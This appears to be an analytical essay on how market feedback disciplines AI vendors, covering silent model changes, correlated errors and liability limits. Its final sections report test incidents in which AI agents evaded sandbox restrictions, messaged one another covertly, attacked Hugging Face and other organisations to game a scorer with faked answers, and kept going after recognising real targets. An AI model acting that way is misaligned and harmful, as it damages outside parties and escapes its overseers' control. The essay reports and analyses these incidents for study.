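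Buyers can run their own tests, but the terms of service at six of the nine companies may discourage it. Cohere's terms forbid benchmarking. The other five restrict using the service for competing products, which a company could interpret to include benchmarking. Testing a model privately before buying it probably carries little risk, but publishing comparisons for other buyers might carry more. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under a competing-products clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns.

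One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence behind each score. The scores measure what companies disclose, so a company with a low score may still rarely change its models. Some hosts disclose more on particular points. Together AI says how heavily it has compressed each model, and Replicate gives every version a unique code computed from its contents, so buyers can verify that they are getting the same version. Other companies could therefore disclose more.

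### Detecting changes from outside

Outsiders can sometimes detect a change that a vendor hasn't announced. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the probability it assigns to each possible token, and some services return these probabilities with the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x" every hour and asks for one token back. The probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because servers process many customers' requests together, so the test compares the average of 24 hourly readings with the average of the next 24 and counts only large differences. In the laboratory, it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring of one model would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

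They tracked 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider, across ten providers. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, of which 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and host. Most of the endpoints served such models, but that explains only part of the difference. Azure, OpenAI and xAI, which mainly served closed models, had three suspected changes in about 11 years of combined tracking, none of them at OpenAI. The other seven providers had 34 in about 31 years, roughly four times the rate.

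The company hosting an open-weight model can alter it, even though the developer can't alter a copy that someone else has already downloaded. An open-weight model may therefore be less stable than a buyer expects.

Chauvin and colleagues could not confirm what had changed. Their method detects new hardware as readily as a new model, and one change it flagged, at the provider Chutes, probably affected only how the system converts tokens into text. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

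*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need the probabilities. It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears. Over 23 days, 8 of the 53 monitored endpoints changed. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. That update wasn't silent, but a customer who had missed the notice was using a new model under the old name.

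A buyer can use these methods to detect cheaply that something has changed, but not whether the product has become better or worse. To find that out, she has to rerun her own tests when she gets an alert.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In early March 2026, users began complaining that Claude Code had become worse. The company's eventual explanation, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributes the complaints to three changes:

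| Change | In effect | Days | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | The assistant seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | It forgot things, repeated itself and used up customers' allowances faster |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | 4 | It wrote worse code |

Claude Code's effort setting controls how long the model thinks before it acts. More thinking usually gives better results, but at the high setting some users waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic changed the default to medium after its tests showed that medium gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. It told users about the change in a message in the product and later made the setting easier to find, but most kept the default.

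The bug came from an attempt to cut computing costs. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Instead it deleted reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, and the model continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. People and automated tools had reviewed the code without finding the bug.

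Anthropic instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and 100 in most final answers. Several weeks of internal testing found no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the limits.

Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but uneven decline. The company's staff and tests did not reproduce the problems at first, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug. Once Anthropic started looking, it still took more than a week to find the bug's cause.

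The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API, through which other companies' software calls the models. A buyer who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in late March would have seen no decline, while a programmer using the same model in Claude Code had a forgetful assistant. Their accounts of Opus 4.6 could have conflicted even though both were accurate.

*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. Many users were angriest about Anthropic's early statements, which had implied that users were largely to blame. Nolan doesn't say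 how many customers left. Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025, to $30 billion, so the losses may have been small compared with the growth. But OpenAI, whose coding product Codex was a ready alternative, launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April, the same day Anthropic published its explanation.

The feedback led to fixes, but slowly. Anthropic restored the high default because customers asked for it, and it credits users who sent reports or posted reproducible examples with helping it find and fix the faults. It also promised to test every system prompt change more broadly, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version of the product. But at least one of the faults was in effect on all but six days between 4 March and 20 April. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, probably because that fault was obvious and reached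 many users at once.

Conditions for market feedback were unusually good here. Many of Claude Code's customers are programmers who use it for hours a day, can compare it with last month's version and have a rival product available. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a week would probably have noticed much less, as would a company whose agents run unattended.

Customers also reacted more to lost competence than to hidden risk. Nolan reports tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1, 50% for Sonnet 4.5 and around 30% for OpenAI's models. The weakness was therefore much older than the March changes, but customers revolted over the assistant's forgetfulness. On this measure, Claude's past record would have predicted the next version well, but few buyers could have noticed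 the weakness by using the product.

This was also not Anthropic's first such episode. In 2025, according to Chauvin and colleagues, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Customers who had treated this as evidence about the company's testing, and not only about Sonnet 4, might have taken the March complaints more seriously.

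Better disclosure might have shortened the search. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies log every change to components such as system prompts, tools and the amount of computing a model may use. Anthropic could not have announced a bug it didn't know about, but a public log entry saying that on 26 March it had changed how Claude Code handles old reasoning would have given users a date to compare with their own problems.

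### The cost of leaving

A buyer who has built software on one model can't leave as easily as a subscriber can. Developers often tune their prompts to a particular model, and even a subtle change to it can make the prompts work less well. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) call this prompt brittleness in *You've Changed*. They add that silent updates can force developers to rewrite their prompts, and that the new prompts are hard to test because the model's answers vary. In one study they cite, 60–70% of coding tasks produced no identical test outputs across repeated requests.

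Suppose a company would have to spend $6,000 rewriting prompts, adapting its agents and redoing its tests to switch to a rival model that would save it $500 a month. If it expects the rival to stay ahead for two years, switching saves $12,000 and is worthwhile. If it expects its current vendor to catch up within three months, switching saves only $1,500, so it stays. Rapid turnover therefore makes leaving less attractive to buyers with a lot invested in one model, which lowers s, the chance that a buyer leaves after tracing a failure, in the formula for a vendor's incentive.

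But turnover also reduces the extra cost of leaving, because the vendor's own updates force the company to do some of the same work. If adapting to the vendor's next model would cost $4,000 anyway, moving to the rival costs only $2,000 more. Each new model is then a good time for the company to compare vendors, so the vendor has a reason to make new models work with prompts written for the old ones.

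A company that requests a fixed snapshot can put off this decision until the vendor retires it. Sometimes the company can keep using the snapshot longer by switching hosts. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September.

Better coding agents should make switching models cheaper, because they can rewrite prompts and run hundreds of tests on a rival's model. If they cut the cost from $6,000 to $1,000, even a three-month advantage would justify switching. But agents that spend months learning a company's customers, procedures and exceptions may become harder to replace. A buyer who can take that knowledge to another vendor can still leave.

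### Sellers that can change their names

A company can retire a model with a bad reputation, but it can't easily abandon its own name. An AI agent that sells services on an open marketplace may be able to escape a bad reputation by changing its identity. Some new marketplaces record agents' identities and customer ratings on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. But the person behind an agent can often remain anonymous and cheaply create a new identity.

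Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent whose good reputation attracts business. In each period it can work honestly and earn a fee, or steal part of the money that customers have entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation. Let f be the fee for each dollar of business, θ the share of each dollar it could steal, and β the discount factor, written d in the earlier formulas. When reputations change slowly, an honest agent expects about the same business in every period, so its fees are worth f / (1 − β) for each dollar of business. A better reputation makes cheating more tempting if

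θ > f / (1 − β)

Suppose the agent earns a fee of 6% and could steal 70%. If β is 0.95, the honest fees are worth $1.20 for each dollar of business, more than the 70 cents it could steal, so a better reputation makes it more reluctant to cheat. If β is 0.9, the fees are worth only 60 cents, and a better reputation makes cheating more attractive because it brings in more money to steal. The agent may then behave well until its business is large enough to cover the cost of starting again, and then take the money. Customers who chose it for its excellent record would lose the most.

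Gatta and colleagues also find that forcing a cheating agent to start again with a new identity generally deters cheating more than letting it continue with a lower rating, because an agent that continues keeps some of the value of its long record. A marketplace can instead require a deposit that cheats forfeit. This usually helps, but it ties up honest agents' money, and in the model they respond by putting less effort into their work.

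These results come from theory and computer calculations, with no data from real marketplaces. The model also assumes that the agent, or whoever controls it, calculates exactly when cheating is profitable. If the marketplace verifies who owns each agent, the owner has much more to lose.

A small company that sells an application built on a rented model could face the same temptation, since it can close one product and launch another under a new name. A large vendor has too much invested in its name to do that. But it still benefits when buyers judge every new model afresh, because the bad model's name disappears while the company's long record keeps bringing in business.

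## When all vendors fail in the same way

A customer who has noticed a failure and blamed the right company still needs a better vendor to switch to. She can learn whether a rival is better by comparing the two vendors' results on the same work, and this information is called the comparative signal. If the rival makes the same mistake, she gains nothing by switching, and the original vendor keeps her money.

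Suppose a lawyer puts ten legal questions, whose answers she already knows, to the systems of two vendors, A and B. A gets three of them wrong. What she learns from B depends on whether its errors have anything to do with A's:

| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions A gets wrong | 2, 5, 9 | 2, 5, 9 |
| Questions B gets wrong | 6 | 2, 5, 9, with the same wrong answers |
| Scores | 7 and 9 | 7 and 7 |
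| Questions on which A and B disagree | 2, 5, 6, 9 | None |
| What she does | Moves to B | Stays with A |

Even if the vendors' errors are unrelated, neither vendor is necessarily better, since B might have missed three other questions. But she would still learn that each of A's mistakes was avoidable, because B answered that question correctly.

Shared errors weaken a vendor's incentive to take care because they lower s, the chance that a customer leaves after tracing a failure. When s was 0.5, the coding assistant's vendor would pay up to $32.40 a month for care. Suppose instead that s is 0.5 only when a rival would have done the job properly, and zero otherwise. If the rival would also have failed at 80% of the jobs the assistant failed, s falls to 0.1 overall, and the vendor will pay at most $6.48 a month.

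When every product shares a fault, a vendor that fixed it could win its rivals' customers as well as keep its own, so competition can reward a fix even when the fault itself doesn't drive customers away. The reward shrinks if rivals can quickly copy the fix. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists such spillovers and high upfront costs among the reasons AI companies do too little safety research. Trout works for a company that insures AI.

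### When the models agree on a wrong answer

Most buyers don't know the right answers in advance, so they may ask a second model to check the first. This works well if the models' errors are unrelated. Suppose each model gets 10% of four-option questions wrong and picks a wrong option at random when it does. When the two agree, the chance that they are wrong is 0.4%. Now suppose each model still gets 10% wrong, but when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time, and when both are wrong, they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time. The chance that they are wrong when they agree is then 4%, about ten times as high.

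The lawyer sees two models agree in either case. If both products visibly fail, she is at least annoyed and may complain or give up on AI, but if both give the same wrong answer and she doesn't know it is wrong, she is reassured. For a buyer who relies on a second model to catch mistakes, shared errors therefore lower both s and n, the chance that she notices a failure.

In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of the world's writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them (5.7%). If their errors were unrelated, each model would have had to get nearly half of the questions wrong to produce that many shared errors. A student who checked one model's answers against the other three would have found no disagreement on these 172 questions.

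### How often models share errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same answer on questions both got wrong. On the first leaderboard this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if models picked wrong options at random. On the second it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33%.

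This measure leaves out how often two models fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to the buyer's situation. It takes the cases where at least one of two models is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. In the lawyer's example, that share is 0 out of 4 when the errors are unrelated and 3 out of 3 when they are shared.

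Some of the agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and a mistake in the answer key would make good models agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for such mistakes in rough estimates of quantities made by 15 small models. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause.

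The same study shows how little a buyer gains by asking more models. If the errors of N models have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, their combined answers are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent answers. The correlation between different models was 0.591, so 30 answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones, and no number of extra answers could raise that above 1.69. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, asking all three was worth asking 1.18 independent forecasters. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1.

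Models that share errors can still differ in quality. When the models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A buyer who trusted the majority vote of 15 models would have scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Someone who knew the answers could have identified the best vendor, and for 98.4% of the questions could have found at least one model that was right.

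Using an AI judge to compare vendors has a similar drawback. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated models more accurate than itself. A vendor that corrected a shared error could therefore score lower for doing so.

A panel of judges helps only if the judges make different errors. On one benchmark in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the majority of an AI panel was wrong on 319 items. For 150 of them, removing one group of judges that tended to err together would have made the majority right.

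Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who used language models to rank applicants for the same kind of job, each interviewing its top quarter. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% would have gotten no interview. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, but an employer who switched models would often have rejected the same people.

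### Why different companies' models err alike

Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard, and two models built on the same architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. On the second leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models, even after allowing for shared companies. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are more alike, so a buyer learns less by comparing vendors on those mistakes.

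Nearly all language models use the same basic design, the Transformer, and learn by predicting the next word of text taken largely from the web. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) found that combining several models worked no better than using one fine-tuned model, and attributes this to their common methods and data. It also found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama were good and bad at almost the same types of correction. But some types are harder for any system, so this similarity doesn't prove a common cause.

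Buying from another company may not be enough to get different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from a different model family did not share fewer errors with the model it was checking. The errors of Google's Gemma and a large version of Alibaba's Qwen were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. The auditor helped most when one model was reluctant to reach a verdict and the other was decisive. The experiment had only six set-ups, so this is weak evidence about what makes models differ.

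Developers can also train a model on another model's answers, which may pass on the other model's mistakes. Outsiders can rarely tell when this has happened. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A common origin would explain this, and training on the same outputs might too, but it's impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

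Companies also share suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* describes data companies such as Scale AI and Mercor that serve model developers, and firms that supply chips, computing and evaluations. It warns that when a few suppliers control something many companies need, a local fault can spread through the whole system.

### Four companies and one testing firm

In the summer of 2026, a fault of this kind affected four AI companies. Irregular, an Israeli start-up, tests how well their models can carry out cyberattacks before release. Some of its test environments were mistakenly connected to the internet, and a few models entered the systems of real organisations.

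| Company | Made public | What the company reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A model had broken into a real website |
| Meta | 5 August | A Muse Spark model had entered another company's systems |
| Google | 18 September | Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May |

OpenAI's disclosure of a separate attack by its models on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came nine days after that disclosure. According to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), Meta confirmed its incident on the day the press reported it. Google also confirmed its incidents only after a press report. According to The Irish Times'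 *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Irregular had told Google about them at the end of July. Google informed the three companies but decided it need not tell the public, because the models had done no damage.

A buyer who wanted to move to the safest of the four companies would have learned little from these announcements. The number of incidents each company found depends on how many tests it ran and how hard it looked, so a company that searched less would have seemed safer. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of records that its first search had missed, and then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. The three incidents in its July report involved six test runs, or about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, but the other companies' accounts include no total to compare this with.

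She might instead compare what the models did once they had reason to think the systems were real. Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases. Of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on, Mythos 5 reasoned that it was still in a simulation, and an unreleased research model stopped. This seems to favour Google, though any of the stops may have been luck. The research model usually kept attacking when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the record, and a buyer has only Google's summary of Gemini's three cases.

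The tester's account, Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, claims that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model because most leading models would have found the target easy. But it traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic described three, so a buyer can't be sure that the companies' models faced the same test. The Record quotes an outside expert, Woodward, as saying that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

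The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's incidents as a problem with the supply of evaluations rather than four separate failures by models. Anthropic had said something similar in July, but by September it had concluded that its models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the internet they had reached was real. The tester's mistake explains how the models reached the internet, but not why some of them carried on once there.

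A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute came closest to a fair comparison, because it put two companies' models in the same setting. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute found 19 cases of models going beyond what the test allowed, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involving another company's models. OpenAI didn't name the other company, though Anthropic has since mentioned an incident in the institute's testing of Claude Mythos 5. Even this comparison is uncertain without the number of runs, because if the other company's models ran eight or nine times as often, the two companies' models misbehaved at about the same rate.

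Anthropic also built a simulation based on Mythos 5's incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. A customer can use these figures to choose among Anthropic's models, and could compare companies the same way if someone ran the simulation on every company's models.

### When the flaws differ

The result of Collina and colleagues, that competition among flawed vendors can serve a user nearly as well as a perfectly aligned model, depends on some mixture of the vendors' goals coming close to hers. The formal condition is

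| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

for every action a that the user might take and every state of the world y. Here u is how much she values the outcome, and U₁ to Uₖ are how much each of the k vendors values it. The weights w are zero or more and add up to at most 1, and c is a constant. The smaller ε is, the closer the mixture comes to what she wants.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant how to repair her house. Each vendor's model is aligned with her goals, except that it may also lean towards expensive repairs and towards praising her ideas. We can plot each vendor as a point, where the first number is its lean towards expensive repairs, the second is its lean towards praise, and negative numbers mean it leans the other way. The woman is at (0, 0). Three vendors at (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are all flawed, but their average is exactly (0, 0), so she is inside their convex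 hull, which is the area inside a rubber band stretched around their points.

If the vendors move to (2, 1), (−1, 2) and (−1, 1), all three lean towards praise. A mixture can still cancel the lean towards cost, but its second number is always at least 1, so the closest it can get to her is (0, 1). Adding more vendors wouldn't help if they flattered her too. This is a realistic worry, because all 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann compared favoured the user's leaning.

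Collina and colleagues suggest that vendors' flaws might differ by chance. If every company aims at the user's goals and misses at random, the misses should scatter around her. If misses in opposite directions are equally likely, a standard result in geometry gives the chance that the vendors surround her. On the two-dimensional map, it is 25% with three vendors, 81% with six and 98% with ten. With five dimensions, it is only 3% with six vendors and 50% with ten. These figures are slightly low, because a mixture of the vendors only has to come close to her goals. But if every vendor leans the same way on even one dimension, the chance is zero however many vendors there are.

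When the condition holds, the user can also do well by consulting all the vendors' models instead of choosing one. If she could learn the best action from a perfectly aligned model, she will also learn it by consulting all the flawed ones, in every equilibrium. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for a less calculating user, who reports her current beliefs and usually picks the action that looks best. This result needs extra assumptions about what she and the models know.

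They also tested whether a mixture of models can come closer to a person's goals than any single model does. In one experiment, a language model with a handwritten prompt stood in for the person and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. A hundred rephrased versions of the prompt stood in for the vendors. The best mixture matched the "person" much better than any single version did, but rephrasing one prompt produces errors scattered around the right answer, and the open question is whether real vendors' errors are scattered that way. A better test compared real people's survey answers with those of language models, and there too a mixture came closer than any single model.

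The evidence on shared errors mostly concerns factual mistakes, while this result concerns the models' goals. If no model knows that a court has overturned a ruling, a perfectly aligned model with the same knowledge wouldn't know it either. So the lawyer can lose the case even when the condition holds and the theorem's guarantee is met.

### A reputation that companies share

Customers who can't tell vendors apart may turn against all of them. Trout describes the damage to the industry's reputation from an "AI Three Mile Island" as a collective action problem. The name refers to a 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station. One company's accident would also hurt careful companies, so each company gets only part of the benefit of its own care.

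Suppose five equally large companies sell AI, and a serious accident at any one of them would cost the industry $10 billion in future profits, spread equally. One company could spend $50 million to reduce its own chance of an accident by one percentage point. This would save the industry $100 million on average but the company only $20 million, so the company doesn't do it. If customers blamed only the company at fault, and it had $10 billion to lose, the company would save $100 million on average, twice what it spent.

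Politicians have already treated the 2026 incidents as an industry-wide problem. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed theirs, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that the companies pause development. Reuters expected the breaches to intensify US government efforts on AI safety, which would affect every developer (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, The Straits Times). Whether customers reacted the same way is less clear.

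Sharing a reputation also gives companies a reason to help one another. Anthropic urged its rivals to search their own records, OpenAI promised to bring companies and testers together to agree on safer practices, and Irregular is writing a guide to those practices. But a company that discloses an incident attracts criticism, while its rivals get a useful warning without being criticized. Google learned of its incidents in the same week that Anthropic disclosed its own, and said nothing in public for another seven weeks.

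## Why one failure must not do too much damage

AI companies were able to learn from the incidents of 2026 partly because everyone involved survived them. Learning from failures after they happen is cheap when each failure is small. If a coding assistant deletes one file from each of ten customers before its vendor fixes the fault, and each file costs $500 to recreate, the total cost is $5,000. If the same fault destroys the only records of ten companies, those companies may go out of business, and the vendor may never get the cancellations it should have learned from.

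The vendor also has to survive, because a bankrupt company can't improve its product, although its rivals may learn from its collapse. The vendor must bear the loss too, but a company that causes far more damage than it is worth bears only part of that loss.

### When the harm is bigger than the vendor

Economists call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm a court holds it responsible for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause an accident costing $100,000. Since he can lose only $30,000, he takes no more care than he would if the accident cost $30,000.

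The same limit applies to a vendor that fears losing its customers. They can take away only its future profits. A court can also take what it already owns, but nobody can take more than the company is worth. If a precaution lowers the chance of a harm by Δp, the vendor will pay at most

k ≤ Δp × min(H, W)

where H is the size of the harm and W is what the vendor is worth. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion harm by one in 1,000. It is worth $100 million to society. A vendor worth $10 billion gains only $10 million from it, so the vendor skips it. A start-up worth $20 million gains only $20,000.

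The biggest AI companies are worth far more than $10 billion, so for them the limit matters only in the very worst accidents. It matters in much smaller accidents for a small company that builds an agent on a rented model, and that agent can have just as much access to a customer's systems as a large company's.

The vendor also escapes the loss if nobody finds out that it was responsible. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that economists had treated this as the same problem as insolvency, and propose separating the two. The two problems compound each other. If investigators have only a 50% chance of identifying the vendor worth $10 billion, the precaution is worth $5 million to it.

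Shavell found that the legal rule affects how much care companies take. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose the $50 million precaution cuts the chance of the harm from six in 1,000 to five in 1,000. Under strict liability, it saves the vendor only $10 million, as before. Under negligence, it removes the vendor's whole expected loss of $60 million (six in 1,000 of $10 billion), so the vendor pays for it. Companies with very few assets take too little care under either rule. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, adds that the comparison between the rules depends on whether care requires money or only effort.

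Customers' reactions work more like strict liability than negligence. Customers can see that a product failed but seldom how much care went into it, so a careful vendor loses some of them too. Some companies could cause more harm than they can pay for. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two remedies.

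Shavell also showed that judgment-proof companies take on too many risky activities. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The equivalent for an AI vendor is releasing an agent it should have held back, or giving an agent access it didn't need.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident is a useful test of market feedback because the failure was public, it eventually became certain who was responsible, and nobody was ruined.

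OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, under fewer safeguards than OpenAI applies to its products. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, away from one another. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to sell. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and agents stuck on these 198 found ways around the restrictions. They left messages for one another in a shared system for storing software, reached the internet through it, and looked for help with the test on other companies' systems.

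The independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' records at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of those joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already found a way to fake the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get the fakes accepted as genuine. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check whether answers were genuine, so the attack gained them nothing.

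| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents regained internet access after OpenAI had rebuilt the system they had exploited |
| 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face reached its peak |
| 16 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, without knowing whose |
| 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity |
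| 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI said so publicly |

OpenAI took about a week to discover an attack by its own agents. In late May, one of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

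Hugging Face, the victim, had to do much of the early investigation. It reported the intrusion to the police and tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial AI models. Their safety filters blocked parts of the analysis, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own computers. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* questions whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's work.

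Hugging Face found that the agents had reached a limited set of its internal data and some credentials, but found no sign that they had tampered with public models. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or on its products. Forlini notes that a similar attack on a bank or hospital could have been much worse.

### What OpenAI lost

According to Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026), OpenAI staff estimated that the investigation used 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips. Three outside experts valued this at between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the type of chip. This may not have been extra spending, since OpenAI could have diverted the computing from its research budget.

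The delays to training probably cost more, though nobody has published a figure. OpenAI quarantined the model most responsible and postponed its largest reinforcement learning runs. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that by 18 August the company had paused training for two weeks on its latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.

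Revenue kept rising, as far as outsiders can tell. The Business Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. At that rate, even the highest estimate of the investigation's cost equals a little over three hours of sales. Axios put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September, but it relied on unnamed sources, and such a large jump in six weeks calls for caution. Neither figure shows how much OpenAI would have earned without the incident.

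The best data on customers comes from Ramp, whose platform businesses use to manage their spending. In April, before the incident, 32.3% of Ramp's customers paid OpenAI and 34.4% paid Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). In August, TechCentral.ie reported that OpenAI had regained ground. The article attributed the movement between vendors mostly to new model releases, and noted that the share of Ramp's customers paying for any AI grew from just over 50% in March to nearly 56% in July.

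That July figure covers only ten days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, so it can't rule out a slower reaction. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the heaviest-spending 1% of Ramp's customers, who account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, spent nearly 10% less per employee than in July. But Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) attributes the decline to summer holidays and falling prices. The average price businesses paid had dropped 41% since March. Ramp's index is also limited because it counts how many companies pay each vendor but not how much they use, and most of the companies are American (The Decoder, 2026).

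Customers had little reason to leave OpenAI because the agents hadn't harmed them, the main model wasn't for sale, and rival companies soon disclosed similar incidents. Corporate advisers mostly told buyers to protect themselves. *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026), which the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group wrote in the week of OpenAI's report, recommended narrow permissions, human approval for changes to outside systems, a tested way to shut agents off, and a trial of an alternative model, but it didn't recommend leaving OpenAI.

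Other kinds of pressure were easier to see, though it is hard to tell which of them changed what the company did:

- **The victim.** Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences and for the release of the attack's details, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reported. By 27 July OpenAI had agreed to neither, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*.
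- **Governments.** Reporters questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Capitol Hill on 29 July, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September, according to Axios. Hacking another company is a crime when a person does it, but the law on AI agents is unclear.
- **Investors.** OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expected its handling of the incident to affect the price. Investors care about future customers, so this may carry some customer pressure indirectly.
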